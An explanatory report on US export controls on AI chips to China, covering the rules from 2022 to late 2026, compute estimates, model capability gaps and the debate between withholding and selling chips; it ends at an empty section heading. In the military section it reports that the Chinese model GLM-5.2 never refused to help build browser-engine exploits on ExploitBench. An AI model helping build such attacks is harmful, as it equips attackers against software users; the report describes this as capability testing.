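# US Chip Export Controls on China: Leverage, Leakage, and Country-Based Versus Performance-Based Rules

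## AI chips and American export rules since 2022

The US chip export controls on China are licensing rules that restrict Chinese access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. It has run the chip controls since October 2022 and has revised them every year, sometimes tightening them and sometimes loosening them. In December 2026, Congress was preparing to vote on chip controls of its own.

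### What an AI chip does

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H200 or Huawei's Ascend, is a processor built to do thousands of multiplications in parallel, while an ordinary processor executes a few instructions at a time. This suits AI because a model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and training and running it consist mostly of multiplying those numbers by others.

By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Llama 3.1, a model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which required roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. One H200 running at 40% of its rated speed would need about 3,000 years to do that, and 16,000 of them would need about ten weeks. Running a finished model takes far less work per request, but a popular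 service handles many requests, and a large model does not fit on one chip. At one byte per parameter, Llama 3.1 takes up 405 gigabytes, while an H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory.

"Compute" means the computing power available for AI, counted as the number of chips weighted by what each can do. Memory speed matters as well as raw arithmetic, because a chip is idle while it waits for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory layers placed beside the processor, reduces this wait by supplying data faster. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts the gain in data speed at more than 130-fold, from 25 gigabytes per second with conventional memory to 3.35 terabytes per second.

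### Who holds the hard steps

No country makes advanced AI chips alone. A few firms dominate each difficult step of production, and nearly all of them are in the United States or in places friendly to it.

| Step | Leading firms | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Broadcom | United States |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States, Germany |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan |
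| HBM (market share in 2023) | SK Hynix (53%), Samsung (38%), Micron (9%) | South Korea, United States |
| Lithography, which prints the circuit pattern | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other chipmaking equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |

China has firms at most of these steps, including Huawei in design and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) in fabrication, but in 2022 they could not match the leaders. According to CSIS, the United States worked backwards along this chain, first blocking the chips, then the software and machines China could use to make its own chips, and then the components it could use to build its own machines.

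### The four tests in an export rule

There is no single ban for an American exporter to look up. The Bureau of Industry and Security instead has exporters establish a set of facts about each transaction, of which four do most of the work: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, and what they will do with it. (A fifth concerns supporting conduct, such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons project.)

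The Commerce Control List classifies advanced AI chips under the code 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. The exporter checks the code against a chart of countries. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, this check depends only on technical parameters and destination. China belongs to Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, so an H200 bound for a Chinese firm in Shanghai needs a licence, while the same chip bound for a British firm in London does not.

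Whether a supplier needs a licence also depends on the recipient. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies and institutions, and shipping to one of them may require a licence even when the item and the country otherwise would not. The list depends on BIS knowing which names to include, and Chinese corporate structures are often opaque. CSIS cites several chip firms in Huawei's network, including SwaySure and Qingdao Si'En, that bought equipment with few or no restrictions as nominally independent companies until BIS listed them in December 2024.

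How equipment is used is even harder to police. The equipment controls target advanced production and mostly don't restrict older generations of chips, so their effect depends heavily on which factory a machine ends up in. SMIC ran an advanced plant next to an older one and connected them with a bridge. An automated overhead track on the bridge could carry silicon wafers between the plants, so in practice they were one factory. BIS responded in 2024 by telling exporters to check whether a buyer's plant is physically connected to an advanced one.

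A licence requirement is less strict than a ban because BIS decides each application under a stated policy. For advanced chips to China, that policy was for years a presumption of denial, meaning that BIS refused unless the applicant showed special reasons. Washington can therefore open or close trade by changing the review policy, without changing the list of controlled items.

### How US law reaches foreign-made chips

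Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, so they can be shipped to China without entering the United States. The foreign direct product rule still gives BIS authority over those shipments. It applies US export controls to certain goods that foreign firms make abroad, if the goods are the direct product of American technology or software, or if they come from a plant that relies on American equipment. The United States first enacted such a rule in 1959, according to *Out of Control*, a comment in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*.

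Those conditions cover practically all advanced chips. *United States Announces Export Controls*, a legal note on the October 2022 rule, states that all high-end chips have some direct or indirect connection to the United States. The rule also restricted "US persons" from supporting the development or production of certain chips in China, which affected American engineers working at Chinese plants.

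BIS can also control foreign-made products through the American parts they contain. These controls normally apply only when the parts exceed a minimum share of the product's value, known as the *de minimis* level. BIS set that level at zero for advanced lithography machines in October 2023. In December 2024 it tightened the rules for chipmaking equipment further, so that, in CSIS's reading, a single American chip can be enough to bring a foreign machine under US control. The change was a response to equipment makers' ability to sell machines from overseas factories to advanced Chinese plants, provided no US person took part, even though those plants could not legally have bought identical machines from factories in the United States.

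*Out of Control* argues that this expansion increasingly conflicts with international and domestic law, but that companies are unlikely to sue, or to win if they do. Foreign governments, which can help or obstruct the controls, may limit them more than the law does. The controls have worked best on equipment where allies wrote matching rules. The Netherlands agreed in March 2023 to restrict exports of its most advanced machines of the older, deep-ultraviolet type, and Japan has adopted equivalent restrictions.

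### Total processing performance

To control chips "above" some level, BIS needs a number. Its measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. A chip typically performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length gives roughly the same result for either format and keeps a manufacturer from choosing a favorable one. If the results differ, the rules use the highest.

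Nvidia rates the H200 at about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800 (989.5 × 16). The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, performs about 148 trillion, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 (148 × 16), just under one of the thresholds BIS set in 2023. Analysts often convert mixed stocks of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total computing power. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, so an H200 counts as one H100-equivalent and an H20 as about 0.15.

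TPP does not account for memory. The H20 can read from its memory at about 4 terabytes per second, faster than the H100. Running a finished model often depends on memory speed, so the H20 is better for that work than one would expect from its TPP, which is about 0.15 times the H100's.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. The first rules, issued on 7 October 2022, restricted sales to China of advanced chips, design software, chipmaking equipment and parts for that equipment. They covered a chip if it both reached 4,800 on the measure now called total processing performance (TPP) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

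The controls initially covered only chips that exceeded both the performance and connection-speed thresholds, so Nvidia could slow the connections on its best products and keep selling them in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 BIS removed the connection-speed threshold. It also extended the controls to chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance per square millimetre was high enough, and required licences for exports to more than 40 additional countries through which chips might reach China.

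On 2 December 2024, BIS added 140 companies to the Entity List and restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), as CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* summarises. The HBM ban covered HBM2E and later generations. Chinese manufacturers had not yet mastered HBM2E, and Huawei's main AI processors still depended on Samsung for it.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses to export advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. After protests from industry and partner governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

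In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, which in effect stopped the sales. In July the administration promised to grant licences, and in August it agreed to grant them in return for 15% of the revenue from those sales.

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to China, this time for a 25% share, with similar terms for AMD, Intel and others. The chips go from the plants in Taiwan to the United States, where they undergo a security review and the government collects the 25% as an import tariff, before going on to China (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The tariff is based on a law about imports that threaten national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* traces the tariff to an investigation, begun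 in April 2025, which found that the United States made too few chips for its own needs. A BIS rule of January 2026 also replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips within a performance limit, including the H200.

Policy tightened again on 19 November 2026, when a BIS rule took effect on remote access, the use of chips in another country over a network. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though many US-headquartered buyers are exempt. The rule formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which had gone unenforced for eighteen months.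 Companies had been unsure which parts of that earlier rule still applied, according to a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, so details may change.

Congress has meanwhile moved to take some of these decisions out of the administration's hands. Three bills are in the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027:

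- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips and bar Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the successor to the H200's, from China for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would require businesses to track their chips, to make smuggling harder.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment.

*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that the three measures were set to join the Senate's version of the defense bill, and quoted a Chinese embassy spokesman who warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains. The measures gained momentum in early December, when lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the suspected diversion of chips to China through Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that denies wrongdoing. The Senate Armed Services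 Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that day that the House could vote within the week. It also cited Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, who said that negotiators had softened the MATCH Act and that the package would oblige the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access.

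None of this was law as of 8 December 2026, as the text still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature. Passage looked likely. However, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, dropped out of the previous year's defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

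### Two disputes

Washington has banned the H20 and then allowed its sale, and has approved the H200 for China while Congress drafts a ban on the next generation. These reversals reflect a disagreement about whether restricting chips gives the United States leverage, meaning the ability to affect what China can do or chooses to do. Some officials and analysts think leverage comes from a lead in compute, so they favor withholding chips. Others think it comes from China's dependence on American technology, so they favor selling chips, or at least the weaker ones. Chips can also be used in bargaining, in which case the controls are valuable partly because Washington can lift them.

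Critics of restriction reply that leakage weakens this leverage. Leakage is any route by which a restriction fails to withhold the capability it targets, or moves demand and revenue to rival suppliers. Smugglers move chips through third countries, Chinese firms rent them in foreign data centres, and Huawei sells its own to customers who might have bought from Nvidia. Much of this dispute is about quantities. If Washington refuses to license 1,000 H200s and the buyer obtains 900 elsewhere, an American company has lost the sale and China has lost very little. If the buyer obtains only 100, the refusal has withheld most of the chips.

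The other dispute is over what should trigger a rule. A country-based control depends on where an item goes or where its buyer or user is headquartered. A performance-based control depends on what a chip, or a group of chips together, can do. Some proposals would instead base access on the buyer's conduct, granting it to any buyer who proves that the chips are secure, stay where they are supposed to be and are used for permitted purposes.

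Almost every rule combines a country test with a performance test. The October 2022 rule named China and also set a performance threshold of 4,800. The remote access rule of November 2026 applies to companies headquartered in China, another D:5 country or Macau, but only once a data centre gives them more than 12 million TPP in total, about 760 H200s. The AI Overwatch Act is a ban on a class of chip for certain countries. The argument is therefore over which test should matter more. The AI Diffusion Rule relied mostly on the country test, since a buyer's tier would have determined how many chips of a given kind it could have. The January 2026 rule made performance matter more. A Chinese buyer who could expect a refusal for any advanced chip in 2024 can now apply for an H200 with some hope of a licence, and for a Blackwell with almost none.

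## Restricting sales to keep a lead in computing power

The argument for withholding chips from China has four premises:

- Compute drives what AI systems can do.
- The United States and its allies control the supply of compute.
- China cannot soon replace that supply.
- A lead in AI brings security benefits that are worth the cost of the controls.

If all four are true, each advanced chip that China fails to obtain makes the United States safer. The evidence on supply is fairly strong. Most of the disagreement is about how much a lead in compute improves a country's models and its security.

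### The Sullivan doctrine

Before 2022, Washington generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead of China in key technologies, according to *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026). The first Trump administration's 2018 restrictions on Chinese chip producers, for example, covered only some of the newest equipment and certain named companies. In 2022, Jake Sullivan called instead for the largest possible lead. He also promised a "small yard, high fence", meaning tight restrictions on only a few technologies.

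In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, the consultant Paul Triolo calls this combination the "Sullivan Doctrine" and finds it contradictory. Officials named chips, chipmaking equipment, AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and green technology as security concerns, so the "small yard" came to cover entire supply chains. Some of that growth follows from the aim itself, because a government that wants the largest possible lead in computing has a reason to restrict anything that helps its rival make chips.

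Several think tanks still defend denying China advanced chips. The Institute for Progress, in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), warned that H200 sales would erode the American advantage. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) calls the controls a valuable tool despite enforcement failures. Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* in July 2026, wants to cut Chinese developers off from American computing power altogether. The AI company Anthropic also supports the controls. Triolo writes that this is partly because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks "democratic AI" must prevail over "autocratic AI". President Trump holds a narrower version of the position. He refused to let China have Blackwell chips, but approved the H200 a month later.

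### What more compute buys

Training is only one use of chips. OpenAI spent most of its 2024 compute on research, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and the rest on training and running its public models. A developer with more chips can therefore try more ideas before it commits to a large training run. Carnegie also expects a national advantage to compound, because more chips lead to better products, and the revenue from those products pays for more research. The Institute for Progress adds that chips determine how many users a company can serve and how long a model can reason about each request. If AI systems do more of the AI research themselves, the chips available to run them may matter more than the chips available for training.

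The computing power needed to compete also keeps rising. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts the growth of the largest training runs at 4.2-fold a year since 2018, so a country with a fixed stock of chips would quickly fall behind.

Company revenues provide some evidence of compounding. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. A chip shortage could explain the gap, but so could giving models away, as several Chinese developers do.

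### Supply and replacement

China has depended heavily on American chip designs. In 2024 Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips, while China legally received about a million Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huawei's roadmap has no chip to match Nvidia's H200 before the last quarter of 2027. The H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's Ascend 910C, but the gap in production volume is a larger problem for China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. Even if Huawei keeps to its roadmap and Chinese memory makers reach their targets, Epoch AI does not expect the gap to close this decade.

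Such forecasts are uncertain. For 2025, the Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. But even if Epoch's figure for 2026 were too low by a factor of four, Huawei's output would still be less than a sixth of Nvidia's.

The United States has much less control over who uses the chips than over who designs them. According to the White House, Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, trained its Kimi K3 model on banned American chips in Thailand. McGuire concludes that China is becoming more reliant on American technology. That supports the premise that China has no substitute, but it also means that the controls did not keep those chips from Chinese developers.

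### How large the lead is

In April 2026 Phillips-Robins and Tan estimated the American advantage over China in total compute at roughly 10 to 1, and probably between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. Nobody can count the chips directly, so analysts have to estimate how many China already has, how many its factories make, how many it imports legally, how many are smuggled in and how long each type lasts.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. The estimate takes estimated sales by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei and divides the chips among owners using company accounts, capital spending and studies of large data centres. It excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

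Other counts give quite different ratios. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counts chips without adjusting for how powerful each one is, and gets a ratio of only 3 to 1.

| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Compute by owner | over 70% (five largest firms only) | just over 5% | 14 to 1 |
| Phillips-Robins and Tan, April 2026 | Total national compute | – | – | 10 to 1 |
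| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Where compute since 2022 ended up, from customs and production data | 72% | 10% | 7 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | Chip clusters by location | about 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 |
| CSIS, end of 2025 | Number of chips | 14.3 million | 4.6 million | 3 to 1 |

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the most detailed attempt to count chips from all sources, estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 460,000 of these come from legal purchases, 450,000 from smuggling, 900,000 from Chinese manufacturers and just over a million from chips rented abroad. China's total is around 14% of the world's roughly 20 million. If Americans had access to every other chip in the world, their lead would be 6 to 1, or about 10 to 1 without China's rented chips.

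A second ChinaTalk article tried to check this by estimating how much compute China's AI services need, and it also arrived at 2.8 million. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the calculation adjusts for idle chips twice. It starts with 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously to serve users, divides by 55% because deployed chips are often idle, and adds 128,000 for training, which gives about 558,000. It then divides that total by 20%, the assumed share of all Chinese chips that are working at a given moment. Dividing only the chips actually at work (about 270,000, including training) by 20% gives roughly 1.4 million. Even with the article's own method, changing the 20% to 10% or 30% changes the answer to 5.6 million or 1.9 million.

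Rented chips are the largest unknown. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that China could be adding more than 60% to its compute by renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity. The United States has a large lead by every estimate, but the evidence does not show whether the ratio is closer to 5 to 1 or 14 to 1. A policy that depends on the exact ratio would need better data than anyone has published.

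### What H200 sales would change

The ratios above describe chips accumulated over several years, while the Institute for Progress projected how the compute produced in 2026 alone would be divided. With no exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much as China. With unrestricted H200 sales, it would get between 1.2 and 6.7 times as much.

The ranges are wide partly because nobody knows how much China would buy. They also depend on whether American companies make full use of Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic, as the upper figure of 49 assumes. This arithmetic is faster but less precise, and the H200 lacks it. Assuming no smuggling makes the controls look more effective than they are, since Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025.

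The Institute for Progress had earlier projected that selling China the B30A, a Blackwell chip designed for that market, would shrink the US advantage in computing power from 31 times to less than 4 times. In the most aggressive scenario, China would be slightly ahead.

Although the H200 is an older chip, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented chip clusters in December 2025 relied mainly on its generation. The Institute for Progress estimates that a Chinese developer could use H200s to build a training cluster equal to an American one for about 50% more money, part of which Beijing would probably pay. Buyers can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, so the number sold matters as much as the model. The January 2026 rule lets Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as American customers do, which Phillips-Robins and Tan say could mean as many as 2 million. That would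 more than double the AI computing power inside China, which ChinaTalk puts at roughly 1.8 million H100-equivalents.

Sales to China can also reduce American supply. H200s use factory capacity that could make newer, more powerful chips. The Institute for Progress argues that when capacity is short, each exported H200 therefore deprives the United States of more compute than China gains. This argument holds only while the shortage lasts.

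### How far Chinese models trail

Since 2023, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capability index has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The US government gets similar results. Its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in spring 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026 with a series of older models on tests in software, science, mathematics and hacking. CAISI used a statistical method called item response theory to place the models on a common scale of ability. Overall, GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In hacking, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

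Other reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it seem almost trivial. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that the best American model led by 2.7% in March 2026 and called the gap "effectively closed" (Business Today, *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero*, 2026). Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, put the gap at around 3% in October (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

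CAISI's individual scores show how both descriptions can be accurate. GPT-5.5 is from OpenAI and Mythos Preview from Anthropic.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| Fixing faults in public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
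| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| Building attacks on a browser engine (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

All three models score near the maximum on the first two tests, which leaves little room for a lead. On the harder tests, the American models score up to two and a half times as high. An average that includes many nearly solved tests will therefore show a small gap. PortBench is unpublished, so no developer could have trained on its questions. CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the result, but it publishes its scores and methods, and its estimates of the gap in months agree with Epoch's.

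Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and described it as comparable to the best American models. A week later, British and American government testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). McGuire interprets the result as a lag of about six months.

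The lag may grow. In November, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described Chinese developers as under pressure from both the new rule on remote access and a crackdown by American developers on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible gap at up to nine months. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and Moonshot has reasons to complain about the rules. Even so, the estimate suggests that compute, more than talent or ideas, determines how fast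 the company works.

### Why the gap between models is smaller

By a rough calculation, a tenfold lead in compute implies more than a seven-month lead in models. If capability depended only on the size of a training run and American runs kept growing 4.2-fold a year, a rival that used a tenth of the compute in the same way would be about 19 months behind (ln 10 ÷ ln 4.2 ≈ 1.6 years). A seven-month gap corresponds to a training run only about 2.3 times smaller.

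This is partly because countries do not put all their chips into one model. Most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier models, according to Epoch AI. It estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, under a tenth of the world total. A Chinese company that concentrates its chips on one flagship model can come much closer to its American rival than China's total compute comes to that of the United States. RAND compares this to a manufacturer with few production lines, which can still make one excellent product but cannot make it cheaply or in large numbers.

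Chips bought before the rules took full effect also helped. DeepSeek reported that the training run for its V3 model used 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, equivalent to about 1,660 chips running for ten weeks. ChinaTalk suspects the true figure was perhaps one and a half times as high, and the reported figure excludes failed runs and experiments. But Chinese customers had legally bought about 116,000 H800s before the October 2023 rule stopped sales, so the run needed only a small fraction of them.

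Distillation and more efficient training methods account for more of the difference, though nobody has measured how much each contributes. Researchers also cannot observe what Chinese developers would have built without the controls. A gap that stays at about seven months could mean either that the controls do little or that they offset Chinese gains in efficiency that would otherwise have closed it.

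Analysts also disagree about where a shortage of compute does the most harm. RAND expects it to limit the whole industry more than any single model. ChinaTalk thinks China may have enough chips to serve its users but lack the best ones, which it needs to train the next generation of models. Moonshot's concern about slower releases fits ChinaTalk's view somewhat better.

### The efficiency objection

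Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the controls treat hardware as a permanent chokepoint, even though AI increasingly improves through better algorithms and model designs. These let developers do more with the same chips, and DeepSeek released a strong model at a far lower price than its American competitors charged. The paper also argues that countries benefit from AI by spreading it through their economies, often with smaller models that do not need the most advanced chips.

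DeepSeek is a weaker example than it appears, because it probably trained its 2025 models partly on American chips from before the October 2023 rule. It also releases its models openly, so American developers can study its methods and apply them to a much larger stock of chips. If both sides become twice as efficient, the ratio of their effective computing power does not change.

That reply works only if the ratio is what matters. If the worry is instead a particular ability, such as breaking into computer networks without human help, every gain in efficiency lowers the number of chips needed to reach it. Denying China chips can then delay China but cannot stop it from eventually gaining that ability, even if the United States gets there first. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' resources and does not propose ending them. It wants to add other measures, including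 checks on who uses powerful models through the cloud. The need to serve models to many people also weakens part of its case, since spreading AI through an economy takes chips too.

### The military case

Triolo mainly objects that officials have never shown how the controls improve security. He sees no evidence that any military uses an advanced generative model in a way that would be decisive in a war. Most Chinese AI applications are civilian. American think tanks have tried to link DeepSeek to the Chinese military, but Triolo finds no evidence that the company directly supports the government, and notes that it had only 139 engineers and researchers when it released its R1 model. The Pentagon has asserted that Alibaba, Baidu, BYD and Tencent are associated with the military, which he finds implausible for consumer companies. He adds that the government did no cost-benefit analysis of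 the October 2022 rules.

ChinaTalk notes that military use of AI leaves almost no public trace, but militaries hide what they do, so this is not very informative about the extent of that use. It estimates that surveillance, military-related and industrial uses together take up 45,000 continuously running H100-equivalents, and it has less confidence in this number than in any of its others. If the estimate is even roughly right, keeping chips from the military would be difficult. A government that gives its army first call on chips could supply it even under very strict controls and leave civilian companies with the shortage. The controls can plausibly hold back China's AI industry as a whole, but keeping chips from the army is much harder.

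Hacking provides the most concrete public evidence that better models matter for security. ExploitBench gives a model 41 real flaws in the engine that runs code in Google's Chrome browser and scores how powerful an attack it can build from each. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 completed 21.4% of the possible steps and, in a separate check on ten of the tasks, never refused to help. An intelligence service would want these skills, and American models have more of them. If Chinese models trail by four to six months, the United States has that much more time to find and repair weaknesses before China can exploit them.

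Supporters of denial also argue for precaution. Chips last for years, so if a government waits for proof of military use before restricting sales, the buyer will already have hardware it can keep using. Some supporters also expect the first country to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to gain a decisive military advantage. Triolo calls this a theoretical advantage five to ten years away. On the precautionary view, though, even a modest chance of such an advantage could justify large sacrifices today.

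The case for precaution does not by itself determine how large those costs should be. CSIS, which favors limiting China's access, complains that the policy lacks well-defined measures of success, so analysts alternately praise and condemn the controls. The controls also carry military risks. Beijing responded to them with licensing rules for rare earths, and Triolo points out that every American missile guidance system contains rare earth magnets.

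## Selling chips to keep China dependent on American technology

Supporters of chip sales to China also want leverage, but they expect it to come from China's dependence on American suppliers. The best known is Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia and ran it until he resigned in November 2026. In April of that year he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made a similar argument in 2025.

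Supporters of chip sales expect them to keep Chinese developers on American chips and software, and to deprive Huawei of orders that would fund its development of better chips. They also expect sales to give Nvidia money for research and American companies some idea of what Chinese developers are building. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology.

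The plan requires a chip that is better than Huawei's, so that Chinese customers will buy it, but far enough behind America's best that the sales don't erode the American lead. Lutnick called the H20 Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and according to Fortune (2025), it was still ahead of anything Chinese companies could make. The H200 fits these requirements less well because its TPP is more than six times the H20's.

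### How CUDA ties a developer to Nvidia

The dependence comes largely from software. Nvidia released CUDA, a platform for programming its chips, in 2007. It has since added libraries of ready-made routines for multiplying matrices, running the common parts of a neural network and passing data between thousands of chips. Its engineers tune these routines for each new generation of hardware. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is about a decade younger and has far fewer users, so a developer who hits a bug is less likely to find an existing fix.

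Most AI developers rarely write CUDA code themselves. They work in PyTorch, a free framework that Meta created, and PyTorch calls Nvidia's libraries. In principle they can point PyTorch at a different chip and carry on, but in practice several things go wrong:

- Leading developers write their own kernels, small programs that run directly on the chip, and must rewrite them for each new design.
- Chips differ in how they round numbers, which can make a training run unstable weeks after it starts.
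- Code that nobody has tuned for a chip may run at a fraction of the chip's rated speed.

Rivals are releasing models while the engineers work through these problems. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, with Huawei engineers helping on site, but had gone back to Nvidia's for training. It still planned to run the model on Huawei's chips.

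The work of running a finished model is much easier to move to other chips, because the developer has to adapt only one fixed program and can check its answers against the original. The cost of adapting software is also mostly the same for a small purchase as for a large one. If the work cost $50 million, it would double the price of 2,000 chips at $25,000 each but add only 2% to the price of 100,000. Lock-in is therefore weakest for companies such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which buy the most chips. Google trains its Gemini models on chips of its own design, which shows that a large company can do without CUDA altogether.

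Huawei has trained large models on its own hardware too. In 2025 its engineers described Pangu Ultra, a 135-billion-parameter model trained on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 Ascend chips. By the six-operations rule, that took more than a quarter of the computation used to train Llama 3.1. AI tools may also make switching chips easier, since models can already rewrite some programs in another language, though adapting code to an unfamiliar chip is probably harder.

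### When dependence gives power

The economist Albert Hirschman explained how trade can give one country power over another in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which drew on Nazi Germany's dealings with its weaker neighbours. In 1938 Germany took more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria accounted for a very small part of Germany's trade. Either government could have stopped the trade, but doing so would have devastated Bulgaria and barely inconvenienced Germany. In Hirschman's account, a country has more influence over a trading partner when the partner gains more from the trade, would need longer and suffer more to replace it, and has stronger domestic groups that want it to continue.

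By this standard, Nvidia's chips look like a good source of influence. Huawei does not plan to match the H200 before late 2027, Nvidia's CUDA software makes switching to other chips slow, and China's internet companies have good reason to lobby Beijing for imports. But for Hirschman, power comes from being able to interrupt the trade, so dependence gives Washington leverage only if Beijing believes that Washington would stop the sales, and would continue them if it got what it wanted.

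A threat to cut off chips is weaker than a threat to cut off oil, because a country needs a constant supply of oil, while a company that can't buy more chips can keep using the ones it has for years. The threat works only because developers need ever more compute. The more Nvidia earns in China, the harder it will lobby against a cutoff, so large sales can deepen China's dependence while making the US government less willing to stop them.

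The threat of a cutoff also gives the buyer a reason to end its dependence. Hirschman later thought he had neglected this, and in his 1978 essay *Beyond Asymmetry* he argued that a dependent country usually works harder to escape than the dominant country does to prevent it. Beijing already wanted independence in 2014, when it set up a national fund for its chip industry, eight years before the first AI chip controls. The controls gave Chinese companies, which had been content with Nvidia, a reason to want it too.

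### The H20 ban and its reversal

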